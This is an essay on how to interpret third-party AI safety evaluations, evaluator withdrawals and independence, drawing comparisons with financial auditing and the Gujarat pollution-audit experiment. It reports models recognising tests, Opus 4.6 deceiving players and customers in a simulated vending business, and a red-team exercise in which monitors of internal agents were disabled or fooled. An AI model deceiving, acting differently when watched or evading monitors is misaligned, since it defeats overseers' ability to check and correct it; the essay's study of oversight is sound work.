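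The same ambiguity came up with GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo found that the model mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that the lower rate could mean the model is less aware of tests or that its awareness is less visible. In one of Apollo's assessments, the model was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. A model that knows it is being tested but misjudges what the test measures could distort its results in almost any direction.

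Apollo still drew a conclusion this time. It found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own) than the older models in its comparison. This is a narrower claim than "the risk is low", and it is easier to defend if awareness affects all the models' results about equally. It gives little reassurance to anyone who wasn't already confident that the older models' risk was acceptable.

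A bad result can also be weaker evidence if the model thought the scenario wasn't real. Opus 4.6 deceived other players and customers in a simulated vending-machine business, but it occasionally indicated that it thought it was in a game. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) treats this as a reason to worry somewhat less about the deception.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported them, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more concerned, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. It added that evaluators cannot settle this by testing a model before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Readers of a cleaner report on the next model should therefore look for evidence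 that the evaluator could still have caught a fault.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 despite Apollo's inconclusive result and said it was still interested in outside testing and in working on evaluation awareness. Its later report on sabotage risk listed external testing among the sources that had produced no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals. The Institute's results can support that statement, but Apollo's work can't, by its own account.

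A critic on the forum LessWrong argued in *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* that Anthropic had buried Apollo's result as a procedural footnote instead of treating it as an alarm. "Buried" seems unfair, since the system card gives the result its own section, in words that Apollo approved. The rest of the complaint is stronger, because the result meant that one of the planned outside checks on the model had failed, and Anthropic released the model without replacing that check. The result is still no evidence that the model was misaligned.

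### When the conclusion is sounder than the argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from its models automating research and development as "very low". METR agreed with the rating but criticized the report's section on that risk in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which it finished in late April and published in May. The review is much easier to classify than most evaluators' reports because it breaks the argument into separate claims and grades each one.

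Anthropic's argument had three main steps: that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, that this was enough to consider the risk low for now, and that the risk of a catastrophe was therefore very low. METR agreed with the first and third but marked the second "Uncertain". AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research.

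Most of the evidence for the first claim came from a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. At first, three employees said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and later reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.

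METR thought the follow-up could have biased the answers, since employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a questionnaire, though it found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw. Its more serious objection was that the lowest available answer, "Unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Even if every employee had judged perfectly and chosen "Unlikely", the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

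METR's review grades each objection by seriousness. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the main conclusion, while a "critical" issue means METR significantly disagrees with the main conclusion. METR found several significant issues and no critical ones in Anthropic's argument, but this result depended partly on outside evidence. Without that evidence, METR wrote, it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers had not been good enough.

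The grade therefore depends on what else METR knows. Suppose two developers submit the same flawed survey. The first has already released its model, and months of public use have revealed nothing alarming, so the evaluator calls the flaw significant. The second has kept its model inside the company, so the evaluator has no such record and calls the same flaw critical. This means "no critical issues" isn't a sound basis for comparing the quality of the two arguments.

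METR's outside evidence consisted of its own test results and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. This is decent evidence about Opus 4.6, but much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic had good grounds for its rating in February, before those months of use. It also can't support the same conclusion about a more capable model that the public has not used, and METR stated that its review did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

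METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the employee who never answered, so it also wrote an updated review without its objection to that account and one related minor point. METR published both versions and recommended the original. It kept its objections to the survey's design in the update because rewording the results could not resolve them.

On 29 April, two days after METR sent Anthropic both versions, Anthropic changed its safety policy. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the company's directors, can now request external reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The timing doesn't show that METR's criticism caused the change. According to an article on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" in its August risk report, but with less confidence than before, partly because its most concrete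 tests were no longer registering improvements in the models. Anthropic's models had also become more capable by then, so the drop in confidence can't be credited to METR either.

The August report also contained a correction. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models, and that it raised one of its February risk ratings from "very low" to "low". METR had reviewed the section on automated research but not those on chemical and biological weapons, so its agreement with the first was not evidence that the others were accurate.

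METR's March review of Anthropic's sabotage report is similar. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was "very low but not negligible", but would have been less confident without several uneventful weeks of public use. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough. METR thought the model could probably recognise many test scenarios as artificial. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested they might have missed more. Anthropic had claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such tests, and METR marked this claim as "Uncertain".

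Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR and revised its report within three weeks. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Better explanation could answer most of the dropped objections, such as a request to spell out which abilities sabotage would require. Resolving the concern about evaluation awareness required new experiments. If an evaluator's objections disappear between drafts, it is worth checking whether the developer supplied new evidence or only improved the wording.

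### Where the audit labels stop fitting

Each of these findings resembles an audit opinion, but none matches one exactly.

| Finding | Nearest audit opinion | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Qualified opinion, for lack of evidence | METR filled the gap with the developer's scores and a trend |
| Apollo on Claude Opus 4.6 | Disclaimer of opinion | The model itself was part of the reason for the missing evidence |
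| METR on automated research | Unmodified opinion on the accounts, with an adverse one on internal controls | The deciding evidence arrived after the public had the model |
| METR on sabotage | Qualified opinion, for lack of evidence | The public can read the objections that the developer later resolved |

METR's review of automated research resembles an audit opinion on internal controls. American auditors of larger listed companies give this opinion as well as one on the accounts, and they can find that the controls are poor even though the final accounts are right. METR similarly accepted Anthropic's answer but criticised how Anthropic had reached it. Calling the review a "qualified opinion" would suggest that METR doubted part of the answer.

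The last row shows one way the AI reports are better than audits. Investors rarely hear of objections that a company resolves before publication, but METR published its first review of the sabotage report alongside its second, so readers can see what METR originally objected to and how much Anthropic changed.

The comparison with auditing is weakest on materiality. Auditors have no fixed percentage for judging it, but they use shared accounting rules, which AI evaluators lack. METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol against a threshold that OpenAI had written, and Opus 4.6 against Anthropic's phrase "very low". METR also objected that Anthropic had not said, even roughly, how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would be compatible with dangerous goals. Without a shared standard, two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to qualify their findings.

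"Pervasive" carries over better, because a weak test can affect many parts of a safety argument, as an error can affect many parts of a set of accounts. The sabotage report described eight ways a model could do serious damage, and METR thought Anthropic's arguments about three of them relied too heavily on the alignment tests. It agreed with the arguments about the other five without reservation. An evaluator that shows which parts of a safety argument a weakness affects lets readers see how much of the argument still holds. If all eight had relied on the same tests, a disclaimer would have been more appropriate.

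Finally, audit rules assume that missing evidence results from circumstances or from the managers. Unlike stock in a warehouse, a model can behave differently because someone is testing it. If managers block evidence, an auditor has reason to doubt everything else they have supplied. If a model spoils a test by breaking the rules, the reader has reason to worry about the model, but not about the developer's honesty. If the test was too artificial, the reader should think less of the test but not change their view of the model or the developer.

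### A model wording

An evaluator can answer the five questions itself so that readers don't have to. The wording below is for an invented developer, Arden, and its model, Larch 3. It takes the word "except" from the American audit rules and names the matter in doubt, as those rules require. The double scoring follows METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the warning against reading too much into a clean result follows Apollo's summary. The wording also includes a figure, fixed in advance, that would have changed the evaluator's mind. None of the four reports gave such a figure.

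> We examined Arden's statements that Larch 3 cannot complete a month-long software project without human help and that it does not sabotage safety research. We agree with the first and reach no conclusion about the second. We tested the version that Arden gave us on 4 May, for nine working days, and our findings cover no other version. We gave Larch 3 software projects that would take a skilled person about a week. It succeeded in 12% of runs if we count those that broke the rules as failures, and in 21% if we count them as successes. Before testing, we decided that we would not agree with Arden if either figure exceeded 50%. We reached this conclusion without relying on Arden's tests. We saw no sabotage, but Larch 3 wrote in 61% of runs that it was probably in a test, and we could not establish how it would behave if it believed the work was real. We therefore do not offer our results as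 evidence for or against Arden's statement about sabotage. The same awareness could have lowered the software results. We think this is unlikely, because Larch 3 did no worse in the runs where it mentioned a test and its results did not fall when we gave it a reason to fail, but we cannot rule it out. More realistic tests might have allowed us to reach a conclusion about sabotage. We estimated that they would take six weeks to build, and on 12 May we asked Arden for that time. Arden declined because of its launch date, but gave us all the other access we requested.

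## Reading an AI evaluator's withdrawal or absence

When an AI evaluator withdraws, readers may have no text to classify. Its contract with the developer determines what each side may say about the exit, and the developer usually has more bargaining power in negotiating it.

### Who controls access

Nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's help. The developer chooses the evaluators, sets the dates, and decides whether they see only the model's answers or also its reasoning and the company's internal records.

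METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much can depend on those choices. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. If Anthropic had withheld that information, METR could have said much less about the model.

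An evaluator that withdraws from an engagement also risks losing its chance to test the developer's next model, while the developer can usually release its model anyway. One reader commented under METR's summary of its Frontier Risk Report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This is a little too strong for developers that have publicly promised outside assessments, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, but either could switch evaluators and still keep that promise.

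Because of this imbalance, an evaluator's dependence on access can make its announced withdrawal more alarming, while a long relationship offers almost no reassurance. Suppose evaluators are so reluctant to lose access that they withdraw from only 3% of developers that have a serious problem and 0.2% of those that don't. If 10% of developers have a serious problem and every withdrawal becomes public, a withdrawal raises the probability of a problem to about 63%, because evaluators leave only for strong reasons. An evaluator's staying lowers it from 10% to just 9.7%. The same reasoning doesn't apply when a developer dismisses an evaluator, because the developer loses so little that it may do so over something minor.

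Confidentiality hides many engagements from the start. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they use codenames to discuss it. This is sensible, since a leak could reveal an unannounced product, but it means that if METR abandoned such a project halfway, many of its own staff might not know.

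### What a developer can block

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and could not robustly measure its abilities. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's write-up. METR told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

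In practice, OpenAI used its review more narrowly. OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and trade secrets, not approve METR's conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It was also free to publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public.

That is good evidence that OpenAI did not distort this report, but weaker evidence about what it would do with a damaging one, because METR's conclusion about risk was reassuring and OpenAI had little reason to block it.

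Statements like METR's also don't cover reports that developers block. Suppose evaluators write 100 reports, of which 10 reach an alarming conclusion, and developers block 4 of those 10 but never alter the others. The public sees 96 reports, and in each one the evaluators can truthfully state that the developer did not change the conclusions. Readers would think that about 6% of evaluations are alarming when the true figure is 10%.

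Developers can also remove parts of a report. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions in a comment on LessWrong. METR had removed some details of a checklist it had asked OpenAI to answer, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions. A list like this helps readers more than a general assurance because they can judge whether the missing material could matter.

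### The silent exit in METR's pilot

The best-documented option for silently leaving an AI evaluation was in METR's pilot for its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed four developers between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and came out in May. A company could leave for any reason, without public mention, until it approved the use of any of its non-public information. No company is publicly known to have done so. METR did not promise to treat a company that left as if it had never taken part, though readers might not have been able to distinguish it from one that never had.

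That deadline apparently let a company read METR's findings about itself before deciding whether to stay. METR gathered information from each company, tested its models and wrote it a private report, and the companies approved what METR could disclose only after that. Letting companies withdraw this late protected any that disliked their results. A deadline before the private reports would still have protected companies that were nervous about joining.

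Suppose six companies join a similar exercise, and the private reports find good safeguards at four and poor safeguards at two. If those two leave, the public report covers only the four with good safeguards. Everything in it may be true, but a reader who takes those four as typical of the six will be wrong.

METR said it offered the exit option because its work relies on strong relationships with companies, which influenced how it designed the pilot. METR also gained the right to publish its report without the companies' approval, which it had lacked in some earlier work. It gave them notice by sending a draft a week before publication, and made minor edits in response to their comments. The exit option may have made it easier for the companies to give up control over the final text, though METR did not present it as a trade.

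The same relationships affected what METR wrote. Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR was fairly slow to object to redactions, and flagged them only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so their absence is not evidence that all four were equally safe.

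METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Outsiders can criticise the exit option because METR chose to disclose it. Other evaluators may have agreed to similar terms without saying so, and it would be unfair to think worse of METR for being open.

### How the terms changed later in 2026

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October 2026. These dates match METR's work on research acceleration at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI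 use.

Anthropic could again redact any non-public information, but this time METR had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. The same terms applied to METR's November review of Anthropic's August risk report.

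These terms include a right to disclose redactions, which helps readers judge a report that exists. They don't settle whether Anthropic could have ended the work early without METR telling anyone, although that may no longer be possible.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions under the arrangement it announced on 15 October. Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

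Five days later, METR published a review that Anthropic did have the power to veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had started work before the announcement and based their review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. They wrote that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that their conclusions had not changed while Anthropic reviewed their work. A developer's latest announcement may not apply to a given report, so readers should check each report's terms.

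| METR's work in 2026 | The developer's power over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Could redact its own non-public information or leave silently, but could not approve the report | METR flagged only the redactions it thought highly relevant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Could block conclusions that depended on non-public information | METR changed no conclusions |
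| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Could review and edit the text | METR signed off on the final version |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Could veto or redact the review | No redactions, and METR changed no conclusions |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR told readers so |

Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve. EconoTimes reports that the six METR employees working at Anthropic use the company's equipment and offices. They can be independent in their funding and judgement but still need Anthropic's cooperation for nearly everything they examine.

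### Why so few withdrawals are on record

There are very few public examples of an AI evaluator leaving a developer, refusing to work with one or losing an engagement. METR's *Updates*, a list of its announcements from June 2023 to November 2026, includes no withdrawal or dismissal. The nearest well-documented case is Apollo's decision not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which was closer to a disclaimer than a resignation.

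Serious disagreement has not made METR leave either. About three months after METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, METR staff were working inside Anthropic. Their continued work doesn't show whether the two organisations can disagree openly and carry on, which would be healthy, or whether METR valued its access too much to leave.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that withdrawals are rare. If five evaluators had left developers in recent years, and each exit had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance that the public had heard of none. Even with twenty exits, the chance would be 12%.

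Many engagements also end without anyone having to make an awkward decision. A listed company needs an auditor every year, so somebody has to report it when the current one is not renewed. An AI evaluator often works on a single model, and its job ends when the report is finished. A developer that disliked the report can just not invite the evaluator back. This is in effect a dismissal, but the evaluator may not know about it until the next model comes out.

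An evaluator's contract may allow it to announce that it has left but not to explain why. Readers could then learn little from a vague statement about how serious the reason was. The terms attached to the evaluator's earlier reports on the same developer may show how freely it can speak. If METR had the right to disclose redactions and then left without giving reasons, its silence would be more puzzling than if it were under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

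### How to test a gap in the system cards

Announcements of withdrawals are rare, so most readers will see only that an evaluator appears in the system card for one model and not in the next. Readers can easily read too much into this absence, and a simple table helps them avoid that.

1. Pick one developer, and make a row for each model and a column for each evaluator. Record what the system card says each evaluator did, and for how long. Mark an unnamed outside tester as unnamed, because developers sometimes use evaluators without crediting them.

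2. Check every gap against the evaluator's own publications, including reviews and work on the company as a whole.

3. Look for an innocent explanation that was public before the gap began. Then check whether it fits the evaluator's work with other developers.

4. Ask both sides about whatever remains unexplained.

METR's own records show why the second step is necessary. METR's page lists its model evaluation reports with their dates. The table compares that list with other evidence of METR's work on Anthropic's models. For Mythos Preview, the evidence comes from online notes titled *METR*, which record that METR and the research group Epoch AI tested the model before its release.

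| Anthropic model | What METR did | On METR's list of model evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | Evaluated the model | Yes, April 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report and part of its risk report | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested an early version | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Tested the model on software tasks | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Assessed its research abilities | No |
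| Claude Opus 5.5 | Evaluated the model before release | Yes, September 2026 |

METR tested at least three Anthropic models and reviewed several of Anthropic's risk documents during a period of more than 17 months for which the list shows no tests of Anthropic models. The gap comes from an incomplete web page. An evaluator's list can omit tests for mundane reasons, and presumably a system card can too.

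METR's reports on OpenAI models have a gap. Its list has seven between August 2024 and November 2025, on average one every 11 weeks. The next, on GPT-5.6 Sol, came 31 weeks later, and the list has none for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in between.

This gap has a good innocent explanation. In a November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) said that it would start assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals, having previously focused on single models. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) later called this approach much more promising for judging the risks of misalignment. METR announced the change around the time the gap began, so it was not an excuse produced afterwards. The explanation also fits what METR did next, since OpenAI took part in the pilot in February and March 2026, when METR's list suggests the two were not working together.

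The same explanation is weaker for any absence after June 2026, because METR has since gone back to testing single models. Its list includes Claude Opus 5.5 but no OpenAI model later than GPT-5.6 Sol. But other evidence suggests that METR and OpenAI did not fall out. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. In November, OpenAI included METR in its embedded programme. The remaining question is whether OpenAI offered METR early access to its later models and, if so, why no report followed.

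Google and Meta are harder to classify. Both took part in the pilot, but as of early November METR had announced no later work with either. Another industry report may still be coming, since METR had tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. METR's work at Anthropic had also taken up staff for eleven weeks. Another possibility is that one of the two companies turned METR down.

Suppose a quiet breakdown would always produce a gap like this, and ordinary scheduling would produce one in half of cases. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so a reader who thought there was a 5% chance of a breakdown should raise that to about 10%. If METR's next industry report leaves out one of the companies without explanation, readers will have more reason for suspicion.

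Outsiders can't check the reasons for some absences. METR names Amazon as a past partner in piloting risk assessments, alongside the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report. But Amazon did not participate in that report, and METR's list includes no Amazon model. The results may have appeared in Amazon's own documents or stayed private, or the work may have ended early.

The remaining option is to ask the evaluator. A clear statement that it was busy, or that the developer never invited it, would remove much of the uncertainty. "No comment" is very little help if the evaluator gives the same answer about every developer, whether or not it has worked with them. It may be more useful to ask whether the contract would allow the evaluator to say that it had left.

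### What deeper access would let evaluators conclude

A short test through the customer interface can show what a model did in that test, but not how the developer trained it, what went wrong when the developer's own staff used it, or whether the company would notice serious misbehaviour.

Developers can fill some of these gaps by answering questions. For GPT-5, OpenAI completed METR's "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. But METR still had to take OpenAI's word for the answers.

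An evaluator can check more for itself when it works inside the company. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the models of the time, whose reasoning the company could read, would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

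An evaluator outside Anthropic could not have reached either half of that conclusion. Someone who knew only that the monitors were easy to fool would have overestimated the risk, and someone who knew only that the company could read its models' reasoning would have underestimated it. METR also says the deeper access in its pilot let it publish a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

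METR has since proposed three questions for this kind of work:

- whether a developer's training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment than its recorded incidents show;
- whether its internal agents could get away with causing serious harm;
- how much AI is speeding up the growth of its models' capabilities.

Answering any of them requires information that only the developer has.

Deeper access would also make a withdrawal more informative, because the evaluator would know more. An evaluator that quits after three months in the developer's offices has talked to the staff and seen how they respond to problems, while one that quits after two weeks of remote testing may have seen only a few odd results. But the evaluator with deeper access would also have more trouble explaining why it left, since its reasons would probably involve confidential information. And if it had moved its staff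 and research plans into the developer's offices, leaving would be harder, so it might put up with more before doing so.

### Whether government testers are less dependent

Government institutes don't need income from developers and can survive a quarrel with one company, which should make them more willing to report bad news. But those that test models by agreement still depend on the developer for time and information. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had three working days with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published the results in its own system card.

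There is also little sign that outside findings, from governments or anyone else, force developers to act. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings of significant risk it identified (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

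The 86% figure probably overstates how often developers ignore findings, because a company can fix a problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator. It also combines all kinds of evaluators, so it can't show whether developers take government evaluators more seriously. Still, it suggests that evaluators of any kind have little leverage once their reports are out. The study recommends formal mechanisms for access, response and follow-up, like those in other regulated industries.

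Government and private evaluators are not always separate sources. METR, for example, lists the UK institute as a partner and funder, so if the two stopped working with the same developer at about the same time, their withdrawals might not be independent warnings.

A government tester may also withdraw for innocent reasons that don't apply to a private evaluator. A new minister may change its priorities, or a budget cut may end its testing of every developer. These explanations are much less plausible if it drops one company and keeps testing the others.

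## Checking whether fees compromise an evaluator

Unlike government testers, most auditors depend for their income on the company they audit, which can replace them. Economists have worked out when this dependence should tempt an auditor to keep quiet, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI evaluators that take no money.

### The price of reporting bad news

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, assumes that auditing a company gets cheaper as the auditor learns how its business and records work. Audit firms competing for a new client therefore bid less than the first year will cost them and recover the loss from later fees. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain that this affects the auditor's independence because the client can threaten to leave, which would end the later profits.

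Say Northmoor's auditor expects to make $1 million a year from the company for the next five years. Discounted at 10% a year, that income is worth about $3.8 million today. The auditor then finds a serious error and knows that Northmoor will replace it for reporting the error. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, which would cost it $10 million in damages and lost business. The expected cost of silence is therefore $2 million, less than the $3.8 million it would lose by reporting, so an auditor that cared only about money would say nothing.

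The result changes easily:

| Change to the example | Profit that silence protects | Expected cost of silence | Better choice for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.8 million | $2.0 million | Stay silent |
| The chance of discovery is 40% | $3.8 million | $4.0 million | Report |
| Discovery also drives away five similar clients | $3.8 million | $5.8 million | Report |
| Northmoor also buys consulting that earns the auditor $2 million a year | $11.4 million | $2.0 million | Stay silent |
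| Only one year of the engagement remains | $0.9 million | $2.0 million | Report |
| A bad report has only a 50% chance of losing the client | $1.9 million | $2.0 million | Report, narrowly |

The third row is DeAngelo's main argument for trusting large audit firms. Profits from other clients act as a "collateral bond", which the firm forfeits if it gets caught. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, also treats having fee income spread across clients as the key private incentive for good auditing.

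Simunic and Stein were not fully convinced, noting that nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. Simunic and Stein found the link between a firm's size and its chance of discovering a problem very vague. The two parts of DeAngelo's definition are worth separating because an auditor can fall short on either one. An auditor with a 90% chance of finding an error and a 50% chance of reporting it will expose 45% of errors, the same share as one that reports everything it finds but does so little work that it finds only 45%.

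The bond also protects readers only if the auditor's other clients want an honest auditor, because a reputation for leniency brings in business from clients who want a lenient one.

### When the payment is access

An unpaid evaluator can face the same choice. Suppose early access to a developer's models is worth $1 million a year to a nonprofit because it saves money on computing, attracts donations and helps recruit researchers. Five years of access is then worth the same $3.8 million, and a report that ends the relationship costs the nonprofit as much as losing Northmoor would.

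In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, METR's Elizabeth Barnes acknowledged that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She noted that developers gave METR free access for its evaluations, and that several also gave it ongoing free access for other research.

The chance of discovery is probably lower than in auditing. When a company collapses, lawyers and regulators go through its auditor's files, but a model with a hidden fault may never cause a visible accident, and the evidence may remain confidential. If the chance of discovery were 5%, an evaluator in this example would need to have about $76 million at stake for honesty to be in its financial interest, and few nonprofits have that much to lose.

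An evaluator working with three or four developers also can't spread its risk across hundreds of clients, as a large audit firm can. But a scandal could drive away most of its donors and staff, many of whom presumably support it because they want developers held to account. That risk may discourage the evaluator from compromising its findings more than the amount of money at stake would suggest.

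Fees can compromise an evaluator without anyone deciding to lie. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work suggesting that auditors cannot psychologically remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator that depends on a developer might sincerely find the developer's explanations more convincing than an outsider would.

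### What studies of audit fees found

If DeAngelo's argument is right, an auditor that also sells a client consulting or tax advice should be less willing to upset that client. Researchers have looked for this effect in going-concern warnings, which clients dislike and which depend heavily on the auditor's judgement.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant association in the United States between these warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. Blay and Geiger (2013), in *Auditor Fees and Auditor Independence*, studied 2004 to 2006 and found that auditors earning higher non-audit fees gave fewer warnings.

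Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange review the dispute in *The Effect of Non-Audit Fees and Industry Specialization*. They report that Blay and Geiger ruled out differences in method and traced the different result to the period they studied. That is a little surprising, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had by then restricted the services auditors could sell to clients. Another American study, covering 2002 to 2013, found no link among companies that later went bankrupt. British studies disagreed, and a German one found no overall link.

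A study that finds no link between fees and auditors' warnings may have missed a real effect. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 distressed companies that pay their auditors high non-audit fees and 1,000 that pay low ones, honest auditors would warn 30% of each group. If fees lead auditors to suppress 10 warnings in the high-fee group, its warning rate falls to 29%. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such groups by about 2 percentage points, so a researcher would probably not detect the suppression. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (Lim and Tan, 2008) notes that the usual measures of audit quality may not be sensitive enough to detect an effect.

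Fewer warnings don't necessarily mean worse auditing. Geiger and colleagues studied 1,791 financially stressed Australian companies from 2004 to 2013. Auditors who earned higher non-audit fees issued fewer warnings, as critics of consulting would expect, but their decisions were also more accurate. They warned fewer companies that went on to survive, and fewer of their clients failed without a warning.

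Auditors that also consult for their clients can issue fewer warnings and still be more accurate. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 distressed companies will fail. Auditors that do no consulting warn 60 of those 100 and 140 of the survivors. Auditors that also consult know their clients better, so they warn 65 of the 100 and only 85 of the survivors. They give 150 warnings instead of 200 and make 120 mistakes instead of 180, counting both missed failures and false warnings. Comparing only the number of warnings would make the more accurate auditors look compromised.

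These studies give good reason to doubt that consulting fees routinely keep auditors from warning that a client may not survive. They provide much less evidence on whether audits are distorted when a company chooses and pays its own auditor, because every company in the studies did so. Testing that would require changing the arrangement.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues did this with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

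The system had respectable formal safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

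The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half to keep the old system. For the other half, they changed four things:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it;
- they paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work;
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks;
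- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these back-checks earned more.

The bonus kept the average fee at 45,000 rupees. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old system and found that its auditors had often underreported pollution. Auditors reported particulate air pollution above the legal limit at only 7% of plants, while the back-checks found it at 59%. Auditors also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the back-checks found 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

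The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors under the new system still placed 39% of plants in the suspicious band for particulates, while back-checks placed 14% there.

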